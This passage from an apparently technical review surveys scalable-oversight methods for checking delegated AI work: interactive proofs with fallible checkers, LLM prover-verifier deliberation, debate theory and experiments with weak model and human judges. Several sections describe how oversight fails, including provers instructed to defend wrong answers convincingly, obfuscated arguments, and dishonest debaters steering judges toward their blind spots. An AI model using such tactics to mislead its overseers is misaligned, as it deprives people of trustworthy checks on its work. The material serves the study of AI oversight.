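The most worrying assumption is robustness. Chen and colleagues motivate their work with a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct, but the obvious program for that task is not robust, because one bad passage changes the verdict. They suggest that redundancy could help, such as taking the majority answer from several people. Suppose the program asks 11 people about each of 1,000 passages. Changing 6 of the 11,000 answers can still reverse the verdict on one passage, and therefore on the contract. The program tolerates only 5 changed answers, so ε is 5/11,000 and the verifier needs 4,400 judgments, compared with 1,000 if one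 person reads every passage. The theorem suits verdicts that rest on many judgments together, but it does not help to find the one false claim in a research report.

The verifier also needs a description of the program. An orchestrator that delegates a task because it has no method for it doesn't have this description, and Chen and colleagues list this case as an open problem. They ran no experiments.

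In practice, the verifier may also reject correct work. The theorems assume that an honest worker can consult the same oracle, so its record is perfect. A language model would more likely predict the expert's answers. If its predictions were right 99.9% of the time, all 688 checked answers would match only about half the time, and the verifier would reject a correct result the other half.

### When the checker also makes mistakes

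Zhang and colleagues build such failures into the theory. In their model, a person questions a language model about one fixed claim. Three numbers describe each round:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly.
- *a* is the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

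A false claim passes a round with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The person multiplies together the bounds for the rounds passed so far, accepts the claim once the product falls to a chosen error level δ, and rejects it at the first failure. Zhang and colleagues prove that the person then accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to everything said so far. They also prove that a true claim passes *K* rounds with probability at least the product of *a* × *c* over those rounds.

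Both products shrink with every round. Each added round makes it harder for a false claim to get through but gives a true claim another chance to fail, so a review can be too short or too long. Zhang and colleagues apply this to Freivalds' check on 20 by 20 tables, with *a* and *c* both about 0.99, and aim to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Four rounds allow up to 6.5% of false claims through. Five rounds lower that limit to 3.3% and still accept at least 91% of true claims. Six rounds no longer guarantee accepting 90% of true claims, so only five rounds meet both targets.

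Most checks are much less likely than Freivalds' to catch an error. Zhang and colleagues' other example is a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once. An organiser picks one requirement at random and checks it against the records. If the schedule has a single conflict, each check has a 1% chance of finding it. With *c* at 0.9 and δ at 5%, the organiser needs 332 passed checks, more than three times as many as checking every requirement once. A correct schedule's guaranteed chance of passing that many rounds is almost zero.

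How well a random check catches an error depends on how far the check spreads it. Multiplying a table by a random list of numbers mixes all the columns together, so a single wrong entry shows up at least half the time, however large the table. Sum-check spreads errors in a similar way. Drawing one item at random from a list of 100 doesn't spread errors, so it finds a single wrong item only 1 time in 100. Much of what orchestrators delegate looks more like the list.

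The organiser can also follow up on entries that look suspicious, but the proven guarantee doesn't include any benefit from those questions, because nobody can say in advance how often they would expose a conflict. The values of *a* and *c* in these examples are assumed. Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method on people, and an average success rate from such a test would not be enough to establish *c*, which has to hold after every possible conversation.

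### Putting a language model in the verifier's place

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) keeps the form of an interactive proof, with language models as both prover and verifier. In its method, Prover-Verifier Deliberation, the prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports the answer with three to five checkable claims. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. The exchange can last up to 12 turns, and the prover may change its answer during it. An answer counts as trustworthy only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

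They tried this on the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The counts below come from Zhang and colleagues' later analysis and refer to the prover's first answer. The last column, calculated from these counts, is the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by this ratio.

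| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 | 12.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 | 3 of 8 | 1.5 |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 | 0.8 |
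| HLE | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 | 110 of 298 | 2.0 |

On GPQA Diamond, two of the three weaker verifiers separated right answers from wrong ones quite well. The answers Haiku accepted were right 93.5% of the time, and the rest were right 51.1% of the time. Sedoc and colleagues reported a smaller gap for this pair, 84.2% against 52.2%, probably from a different run. The Gemini prover gave only eight wrong answers, too few to tell how well its verifier did.

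On HLE, the same Sonnet and Haiku pair failed. The answers Haiku accepted were right 15.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the others. That difference could be chance, but there is no evidence that the answers Haiku accepted were more likely to be right. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it half understood and accepted those it could not assess at all. When Gemini 3.1 Pro checked GPT-5.5 on HLE, accepted answers were still more likely to be right than the others, although Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted more than a third of the wrong answers. It is also one of the stronger models in the study, so this result is little evidence about weak checkers.

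A simpler method did about as well on GPQA Diamond. Sedoc and colleagues had Sonnet answer each question eight times and trusted it only when all eight answers agreed. Those answers covered 72% of the questions and were right 91.5% of the time. In the matching run, deliberation with Haiku covered 77% and was right 84.2% of the time. Deliberation used about three model calls per question instead of eight, and it caught some different errors. Both methods trusted an answer on 54% of the questions, and those answers were right 96.3% of the time.

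Zhang and colleagues also tested dishonest provers. They gave Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 false defences. When they also told Sonnet that its verifier was a smaller model and asked it to stay convincing, Haiku accepted 18, though the difference could be chance. Both rates are lower than the 15% of honest wrong answers that Haiku accepted, but that may be partly because the false defences covered easy questions too, while honest mistakes cluster on the hard ones.

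No number of such tests would establish soundness. The bound of one half for Freivalds' check follows from algebra and covers every table a worker could return. Haiku's rates were measured with one prover following two sets of instructions, and a third set might do much better. An orchestrator also can't assume that repeating the review will reduce the chance of error. Repeating Freivalds' check with fresh coin tosses gives it a new chance of at least one half to catch the same error, but a model that accepts a false argument may well accept it every time. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, repeated GPT-4o's mistake about the primes in its own explanation. Sedoc and colleagues state that the formal guarantees do not transfer to their method.

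### Training for interactive proofs

Hammond and Adam-Day tried to get closer to the guarantee by training both the prover and the verifier. In their game, the verifier commits to a strategy, the prover responds, and both are scored on their worst cases. They prove that if a problem has a valid proof system, a pair of strategies forms such a system exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium of this game. But this theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and training usually improves average performance, while soundness depends on the worst case.

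In Hammond and Adam-Day's main experiment, GPT-4o tried to help a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, decide whether short Python programs met their specifications. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, interaction had raised the verifier's accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Some of that advantage came from a weak baseline, since a change to the training method made the lone verifier much more accurate. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the approach in its current form as a guarantee of safety, and add that it partly trains a strong model to mislead a weaker one.

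Self-Proving Models, which Noga Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2024, keep the guarantee by training only the prover. The verifier is a fixed algorithm from an existing interactive proof. As Zhang and colleagues explain, soundness then holds against every prover, while the model's success at proving its correct answers is an average over the inputs it is likely to receive. Poor training therefore leads to more rejected work but doesn't change the bound on false acceptances. As Chen and colleagues note, the method covers only computations that already have an interactive proof. This excludes most of the work that orchestrators now give to a model judge.

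## Why might debate between strong models help a weak judge?

Debate is an attempt to extend interactive proofs to work that depends on human judgment by adding a second strong model. Each model argues for its own answer, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Because only one debater can win, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train models more capable than the people supervising them.

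The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example, Alice and Bob advise someone on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Even a judge who wouldn't have thought of the passport learns about it, because a debater who knows the strongest objection has an incentive to raise it.

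### A dispute over 1,024 ledger entries

Suppose two workers add up a ledger of 1,024 payments. Alice reports a total of £51,290 and Bob reports £51,200. The judge has no time to add the entries, so it asks each worker for the totals of the first and second halves. It checks that each worker's two figures add up to that worker's total. If they do, Alice and Bob must disagree about at least one half, because their totals differ. The judge picks a half they disagree about and repeats the question for that half.

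| Entries in dispute | Alice's total | Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,024 | £51,290 | £51,200 |
| 513 to 1,024 | £25,590 | £25,500 |
| 513 to 768 | £12,840 | £12,750 |
| … | … | … |
| 699 to 700 | £190 | £100 |
| 700 | £140 | £50 |

After ten halvings, only entry 700 is left. The judge looks at the invoice, sees £50, and rules for Bob. It has done 20 additions and read one entry. If it had read ten entries at random instead, it would have had about a 1% chance of finding the mistake.

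The method follows Irving and colleagues' protocol for counting prime numbers, which spares the judge much more work. If two debaters disagree about how many primes lie below 2¹⁰⁰, they need to halve the disputed range 100 times to reach a single number, which the judge then tests. The judge could not feasibly count the primes itself.

Debate works for the ledger dispute partly because the total can be split into two halves. If Alice's total is false, she must give a false figure for at least one half, and she cannot change it later. A question like "Was this spending reasonable?" can't be split this way. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate follows one line of argument, while many judgments weigh several together. They also acknowledge that when the considerations do not simply add up, it is unclear whether examining one of them gives the right answer.

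Debate also works because the judge can settle the question that remains at the end. Sometimes it can do this without understanding the subject, by checking whether a conclusion follows from premises that both debaters accept. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some questions stay difficult even when split into smaller ones, such as how relevant an experiment is to whether a model is scheming, and that experts may disagree about the answer. In the mathematical model of *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a debate always ends with the judge choosing between two positions, so a very weak judge does little better than chance.

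### What perfect debaters could achieve

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show how much debate could add in principle. Let *H* be a fast procedure that the judge follows, and *q* the question. A judge working alone can answer only the questions that *H* can answer directly. If one worker can supply a certificate *x*, the judge can confirm any answer for which

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1,

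meaning that some *x* passes the check. These are the NP problems. With an opponent, the condition becomes

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

meaning that Alice has an argument *x* that survives every possible reply *y*. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all". When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class that Shamir's theorem covers with a single prover.

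The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge follows *H* without error. It also allows a different *H* for each kind of problem. It therefore doesn't show what a particular person or small model can judge.

Chen and colleagues explain that debate's advantage over a single prover is that its theorem still holds when the task includes questions for a human expert. The earlier program, for example, reports whether an expert said yes an odd number of times, and a verifier facing one prover has to check all 10,000 answers. If there are two debaters who can both predict the expert, Bob can point to an answer that Alice got wrong, and the judge has to ask the expert only that question.

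*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate together, that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right answer. In the paper's main protocol, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob gives the number of a step that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, then checks Alice's result for that step against its two inputs. For a calculation with *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. If there are about a million steps, that is 20 bits to find the step and three to check it.

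"Debate is efficient with your time" proves that the problems debate can settle efficiently are exactly those for which the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, it estimates that the judge would read around 20 bits, however complex the problem. That is optimistic, because 20 bits is roughly the minimum for any problem of that size in which every input bit matters. If checking the original debate took a trillion steps, the paper's method would need 43 bits. The judge would still read very little and make only one real judgment, about whether a single step is right, but if it got that judgment wrong, the wrong debater would win.

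### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which makes obfuscated arguments possible, a problem Beth Barnes described in 2020. A debater breaks a false claim into many steps, at least one of which must be wrong, but neither debater can work out which.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her 1,000 claims is false. But if he could reliably find the false one, he could divide that range into smaller ones and repeat the search until he found a factor, and no publicly known method can factor a number this large in a practical amount of time. If he picks a range at random,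 he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Alice doesn't know which range contains the factor either, so she can make the argument without having a particular lie to hide.

In this case Bob could show the judge his test instead. But for a long scientific argument, he might only have good reason to suspect that the conclusion is wrong. When Bob can't locate an error, a judge will accept false claims if it always sides with Alice and reject true ones if it always sides with Bob.

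*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by limiting debate to tasks with written instructions that an honest debater can carry out in a polynomial number of steps. Bob can then run the same instructions, compare his record with Alice's, and find where hers goes wrong, even if she used far more computing power. In the example, Alice would have to run the primality test because she couldn't finish searching every range.

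The protocol also handles human judges who don't always give the same answer. At each step that needs a human judgment, Alice states the probability that the person would say yes. Each debater then contributes to a random number that decides which answer goes into the record, so Alice can't pick a run of convenient answers. Bob can stop the debate by disputing any probability, and the judge tests it by asking the person that question repeatedly.

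This also requires that small errors in these probabilities have only a limited effect on the final answer. If every probability is off by at most a small amount δ, the chance of a final "yes" must change by at most *K*δ, for some constant *K*. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol with explicit numbers. Even when *K* is 1, its formula requires the judge to sample the disputed answer roughly 20 to 30 million times, depending on the base of the logarithm. Proofs like this often use much larger constants than necessary, but "efficient" here does not imply a small number of samples.

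Many tasks have no instructions short enough to carry out in full. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses some of these. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true, not which one is false. Alice then picks an estimate that she says is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way. If Alice has no idea where the flaw is, she can't reliably pick out a bad estimate.

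The condition, called stability, is that the main conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. Alice's 1,000 ranges fail this condition because Bob might reasonably call each of her claims 99.9% likely, yet whether the number is prime depends on the remaining 0.1%.

### Using arguments that can survive a few errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Suppose Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that 66 of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it, and the judge has agreed to go by the majority. If the majority are not in fact correct and supportive, at most 49 are, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of catching a false claim.

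If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false claim could reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses. An honest Alice has to find an argument that can survive some errors.

The debaters can repeat this inside each claim. With 99 claims at the first level and 99 more inside each claim, the third level has 970,299 claims. If Bob has a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each level, he catches Alice in a single debate with probability at least 1/64, so he has at least a 99% chance of catching her at least once in 293 debates. Each debate ends with one human judgment.

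Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that honest debaters do well on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy may depend on how Alice cheats. Li and colleagues' guarantee, however, covers every question in the class, and Bob can follow the same procedure against any opponent. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. Further progress would require assumptions about how people judge, such as which questions they tend to get right.

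These protocols deal with obfuscated arguments mainly by excluding them. They stop Alice from winning with a chain in which one false step would matter, but they don't help Bob find the one false step in a chain of 1,000. This restriction seems reasonable for claims supported by many independent pieces of evidence. But like the robustness condition for a single prover, it excludes work in which every step has to be right, such as many contracts and security reviews.

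### When the judge is wrong in predictable places

All of these theorems treat the human judge's answers as the standard of truth. If the judge sometimes makes mistakes, debate can make those mistakes more damaging, because a dishonest debater can steer the dispute towards them. Suppose the judge of the ledger always misreads refunds as payments, and 1% of the entries are refunds. A random check would rarely land on a refund, but Alice needs only one of the ledger's ten or so refunds. By reporting a £45 refund as a £45 payment, she raises the total by £90. Bob correctly narrows the dispute to that entry, but the judge misreads it and rules for Alice.

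Irving and colleagues raised a similar worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, contested values, limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning and limited expertise. They argue that researchers have studied these problems too little, given how much of AI training depends on human judgment. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) applies the concern to debate. A model writes each speech from a fixed list of facts, with a separate plan for the style. A judge that responds to style could then change its verdict without hearing a false statement.

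One remedy that Irving and colleagues suggest is a majority vote among several judges. If each of 11 judges is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 92% of the time. Juries therefore defend well against occasional slips. They could also help with Li and colleagues' protocol, where Alice loses if a single claim is judged false. If a single judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would get through all 293 debates only about 5% of the time.

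A jury is much less useful against errors that its members share. If most people misread a certain kind of entry, so that each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 11 judges is right only 25% of the time. A dishonest debater would look for those questions. *SLMJury* (2026) found this limit with model judges outside debate. The best jury of three scored only 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. The case for juries is therefore strongest when the members have different training and information, because a debater who exploits one member's blind spot still has to persuade the rest.

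*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes designing the debate so that its outcome stays safe even if the judges are consistently wrong on a small fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which ones. Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known right answer. This objection is serious because researchers who measure judges' error rate on questions with known answers would have to assume that it carries over to the harder questions for which they want debate.

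### From ideal players to trained models

A theorem that honesty is the best strategy doesn't show that training will produce honest debaters. Irving and colleagues describe how training could fail. Two models learn to be honest, then gradually forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Irving and colleagues also warn that a much stronger debater may tell lies that the other can't refute. Using copies of the same model solves that problem, but the copies may share mistakes. If both workers report the same wrong total, they have nothing to debate.

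*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that earlier theory mostly analysed the game between the debaters and ignored the training. It proves that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a model learns, and that in some cases an adversarial debate isn't the best way to learn from a judge.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that besides debate, developers would need good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and some guarantee that training explores the possible strategies well enough. Even then, its argument that the trained model would behave well covers only settings where single mistakes do not do much harm, and requires training to continue while the model is in use.

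In the 2018 proposal, models debate during training, and the finished model can then answer questions without debating. An orchestrator would usually ask two existing workers to debate a result instead, and those workers may never have learned to find each other's errors. The second worker also needs access to the same files and tools as the first, since it can't dispute entry 700 without seeing the ledger.

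## Do weak judges decide better after a debate in experiments?

Debate has improved weak judges' decisions in some experiments, made no difference in others, and sometimes made them worse. In the experiments below, researchers instructed existing models to debate without training them for it, which is also what an orchestrator would usually do.

### Hidden and visible evidence

The first clear success with model debaters came from a reading test. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Two copies of a strong model had the story, and one argued for the right answer while the other argued for a wrong one. They could quote from the story, and a program confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and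 48% without help. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help.

The comparison condition was consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions that model. Model judges were right in 54% of consultancies and human judges in 78%. When the researchers selected the most persuasive of several arguments, model judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

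This is good evidence that debate can get information to a judge who lacks it. But a model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so an orchestrator that can open the worker's files should probably do that first. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was right.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) added mathematics, logic and science questions on which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater, debate slightly improved GPT-3.5's judging and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro's. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after a debate than alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Three rounds of argument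 helped no more than one.

### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removes the assigned positions. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic, which is another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. Both then make further speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the paper's version of consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

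The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. Each puzzle requires inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. Hidden tests or answer grids determined which solutions were right.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". For each verdict,

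F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *e*),

where *h* is the number of times the judge gives that verdict rightly and *e* is its total number of errors. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose a worker solves 74 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 70 of the correct solutions and 16 of the 26 wrong ones. It has made 20 errors, so F1 is 140/160, or 0.875, for "correct" and 20/40, or 0.5, for "incorrect". Macro-F1 is about 0.69. A judge that accepted everything would be right 74% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.43.

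Qwen3.5-35B got results close to those numbers when it judged solutions by the larger Qwen3.5-122B after a consultancy. After a debate, it accepted about 9 of every 26 wrong solutions instead of 16, and it accepted as many correct solutions as it did after a consultancy. Its macro-F1 rose to 0.83. About 89% of the solutions it accepted were correct, up from about 81%. If it had accepted every solution, 74% would have been correct.

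The table shows the percentage of wrong verdicts for all five pairs of models. "Judge alone" means the judge saw the solution but no speeches. The critic's figures are calculated from the published counts.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Judge alone | Critic | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2 | 9.1 | 19.2 | 8.3 | +14.0 points |
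| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.0 | 21.9 | 30.3 | 19.3 | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7 | 10.7 | 19.5 | 12.1 | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 16.7 | 20.3 | 18.1 | 16.9 | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 25.1 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 22.4 | −0.2 points |

The Gemini and Claude pairs worked on the ARC puzzles, and the other three worked on code. Debate clearly helped the first three judges, although with only 120 puzzles, the true gains for Gemini and Claude could be from 6 to about 25 points. The changes for the last two judges are small enough to be chance. The Qwen3.5-35B judge gained 7.3 points when given simpler instructions, so the gains for the three successful pairs range from about 7 to 16 points.

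### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims.

The table supports the requirement for a better critic. In the three successful pairs, the critic made far fewer errors than the judge did alone. The gpt-oss critic made more errors than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic made only slightly fewer. In every pair, the critic was better than the judge at solving problems, and the models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so neither of these advantages was enough for a pair to succeed.

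The requirement that the judge check the critic's claims comes from reading the transcripts. One programming problem called for a program that would build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total, or report that no such tree existed. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposed program would accept a request for 3. Judging alone, Qwen3.5-35B worked through the sample inputs and approved the program. When the critic pointed out that the program's lower limit was too low, the judge calculated the correct limit itself, made up a test case that neither debater had tried, and rejected the program.

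The gpt-oss-20B judge handled a similar objection badly. A program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic named that input but got the program's output wrong. The judge replied with a table stating that the program had a special case for 0 and printed 1. The program had no such special case, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of transcripts for signs that the judge had done its own checking. For judges in the successful pairs, Claude found such signs in 78–100% of the transcripts with correct verdicts. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These two judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. No person checked Claude's labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the fall for gpt-oss-20B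 is very large.

The evidence for the two conditions is only suggestive. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A critic no better than the judge would be enough to explain both failures, because the judge would gain nothing by listening to it. The successful pairs were also the most capable, which may explain their success.

### How much the judge adds

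A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate. In the three successful pairs, judges that saw only the critic's first message agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges that saw the full debate. With Claude Opus, the short version cost about $0.76 per puzzle and the full debate $1.55. Adding a second consultant, which solved the problem separately and defended its own solution, did not significantly help Qwen3.5-35B, and it made Qwen3-4B worse. The benefit therefore seems to come from having the solution examined, not from giving the judge more to read.

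In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within about three points of the critic's own, so an orchestrator that adopted the critic's verdict would have done about as well. Using a larger judge also made little difference when there was a critic. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 after a consultancy but stayed at about 0.83 to 0.84 after a debate.

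This result is encouraging for using a cheap orchestrator, but the orchestrator then has to trust the critic instead of the worker. The critics in this experiment were trying to be accurate. The judge's own checking would matter more with a careless or deceptive critic.

Critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, but on the programming problems they also rejected correct ones, in 3% to 11% of all cases. In one case, the critic traced a correct program by hand, failed to update a variable, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. A judge that only reads could easily accept the critic's conclusion, but an orchestrator that can run code could settle the dispute by running the program on that input.

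### People and models judging factual claims

Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026) studied whether debate can change a mistaken belief. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about 10 scientific and technological developments. One false statement was that US policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, which a person who thinks such airliners never existed is likely to believe. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement in three speeches of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

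In the table, *p* is the probability of a change at least as large as the one shown if debate made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below .05.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
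| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

The human result is weaker than it looks. Of 92 people, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 (57.6%) did afterwards. They started below the 50% expected from guessing, and the study was designed so that about half of them would begin with a false general belief. Random answers the second time would still have raised their expected score to 50%, and 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above that. People in the consultancy condition finished nine points lower, at 48.75%, but that difference could also be due to chance.

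Other results from the study make a real benefit more likely. In a separate group, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after people read a debate and before they discussed it with others. That rise was not significant after correction for the number of tests, but across both groups 61.3% of the answers after a debate were right, which is hard to explain by guessing.

The paper's title also overstates the results for models. Debate significantly helped GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4's drop in accuracy was not quite significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell after a consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so it may struggle with persuasive arguments for false claims in general. Even after its accuracy fell, it was right much more often than the people were. The clearest warning in the table is the drop in Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, from fairly accurate to roughly guessing.

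Carro and colleagues also gave some judges a false belief in their instructions. After a debate, these judges' accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. The instructions told judges to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if given good reasons, so these results may partly measure how each model handled the conflicting instructions.

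They also tested the juries that other researchers had proposed as a defence against judges' biases. Groups of people did best when they voted after the debate with votes weighted by confidence, which raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate added nothing. Voting did not significantly help panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, in which some copies had true beliefs in their instructions and others had false ones. When three copies had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because members in the minority often gave in whether or not they were right. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different invented personalities, so the benefit may not come from mixing models.

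### Letting the advisers change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests a way to spare a weak judge from choosing between two expert arguments. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge then gives its answer.

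The experiment used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that two models had answered differently, one of them correctly. The advisers were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading two separate arguments | 57.0% |
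| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger adviser's answer | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points, and debate did no better than picking one of the two advisers' answers at random. The last row is the most useful comparison for an orchestrator. If the orchestrator knows from past results which worker is usually better, ignoring the discussion and taking that worker's answer would have been slightly more accurate. Disagreement resolution beat reading two separate arguments by 13 points when the advisers were GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but did about three points worse when they were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

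The judge did almost no checking in this protocol. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. When the advisers agreed on a wrong answer, which the paper calls an agreement trap, the judge almost never caught it. The advisers' stated confidence did little to help identify wrong answers, because it was usually high even when they kept or adopted one.

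With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges, but did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse than debate for the two stronger groups. This is because the advisers settle the answer themselves in disagreement resolution, so the result is about the same whoever the judge is, whereas better judges can make more use of a debate. Disagreement resolution may therefore suit an orchestrator too weak to judge at all. The paper assumes that the advisers are honest, however, so the orchestrator would need good reason to trust its workers.

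### Why the results differ

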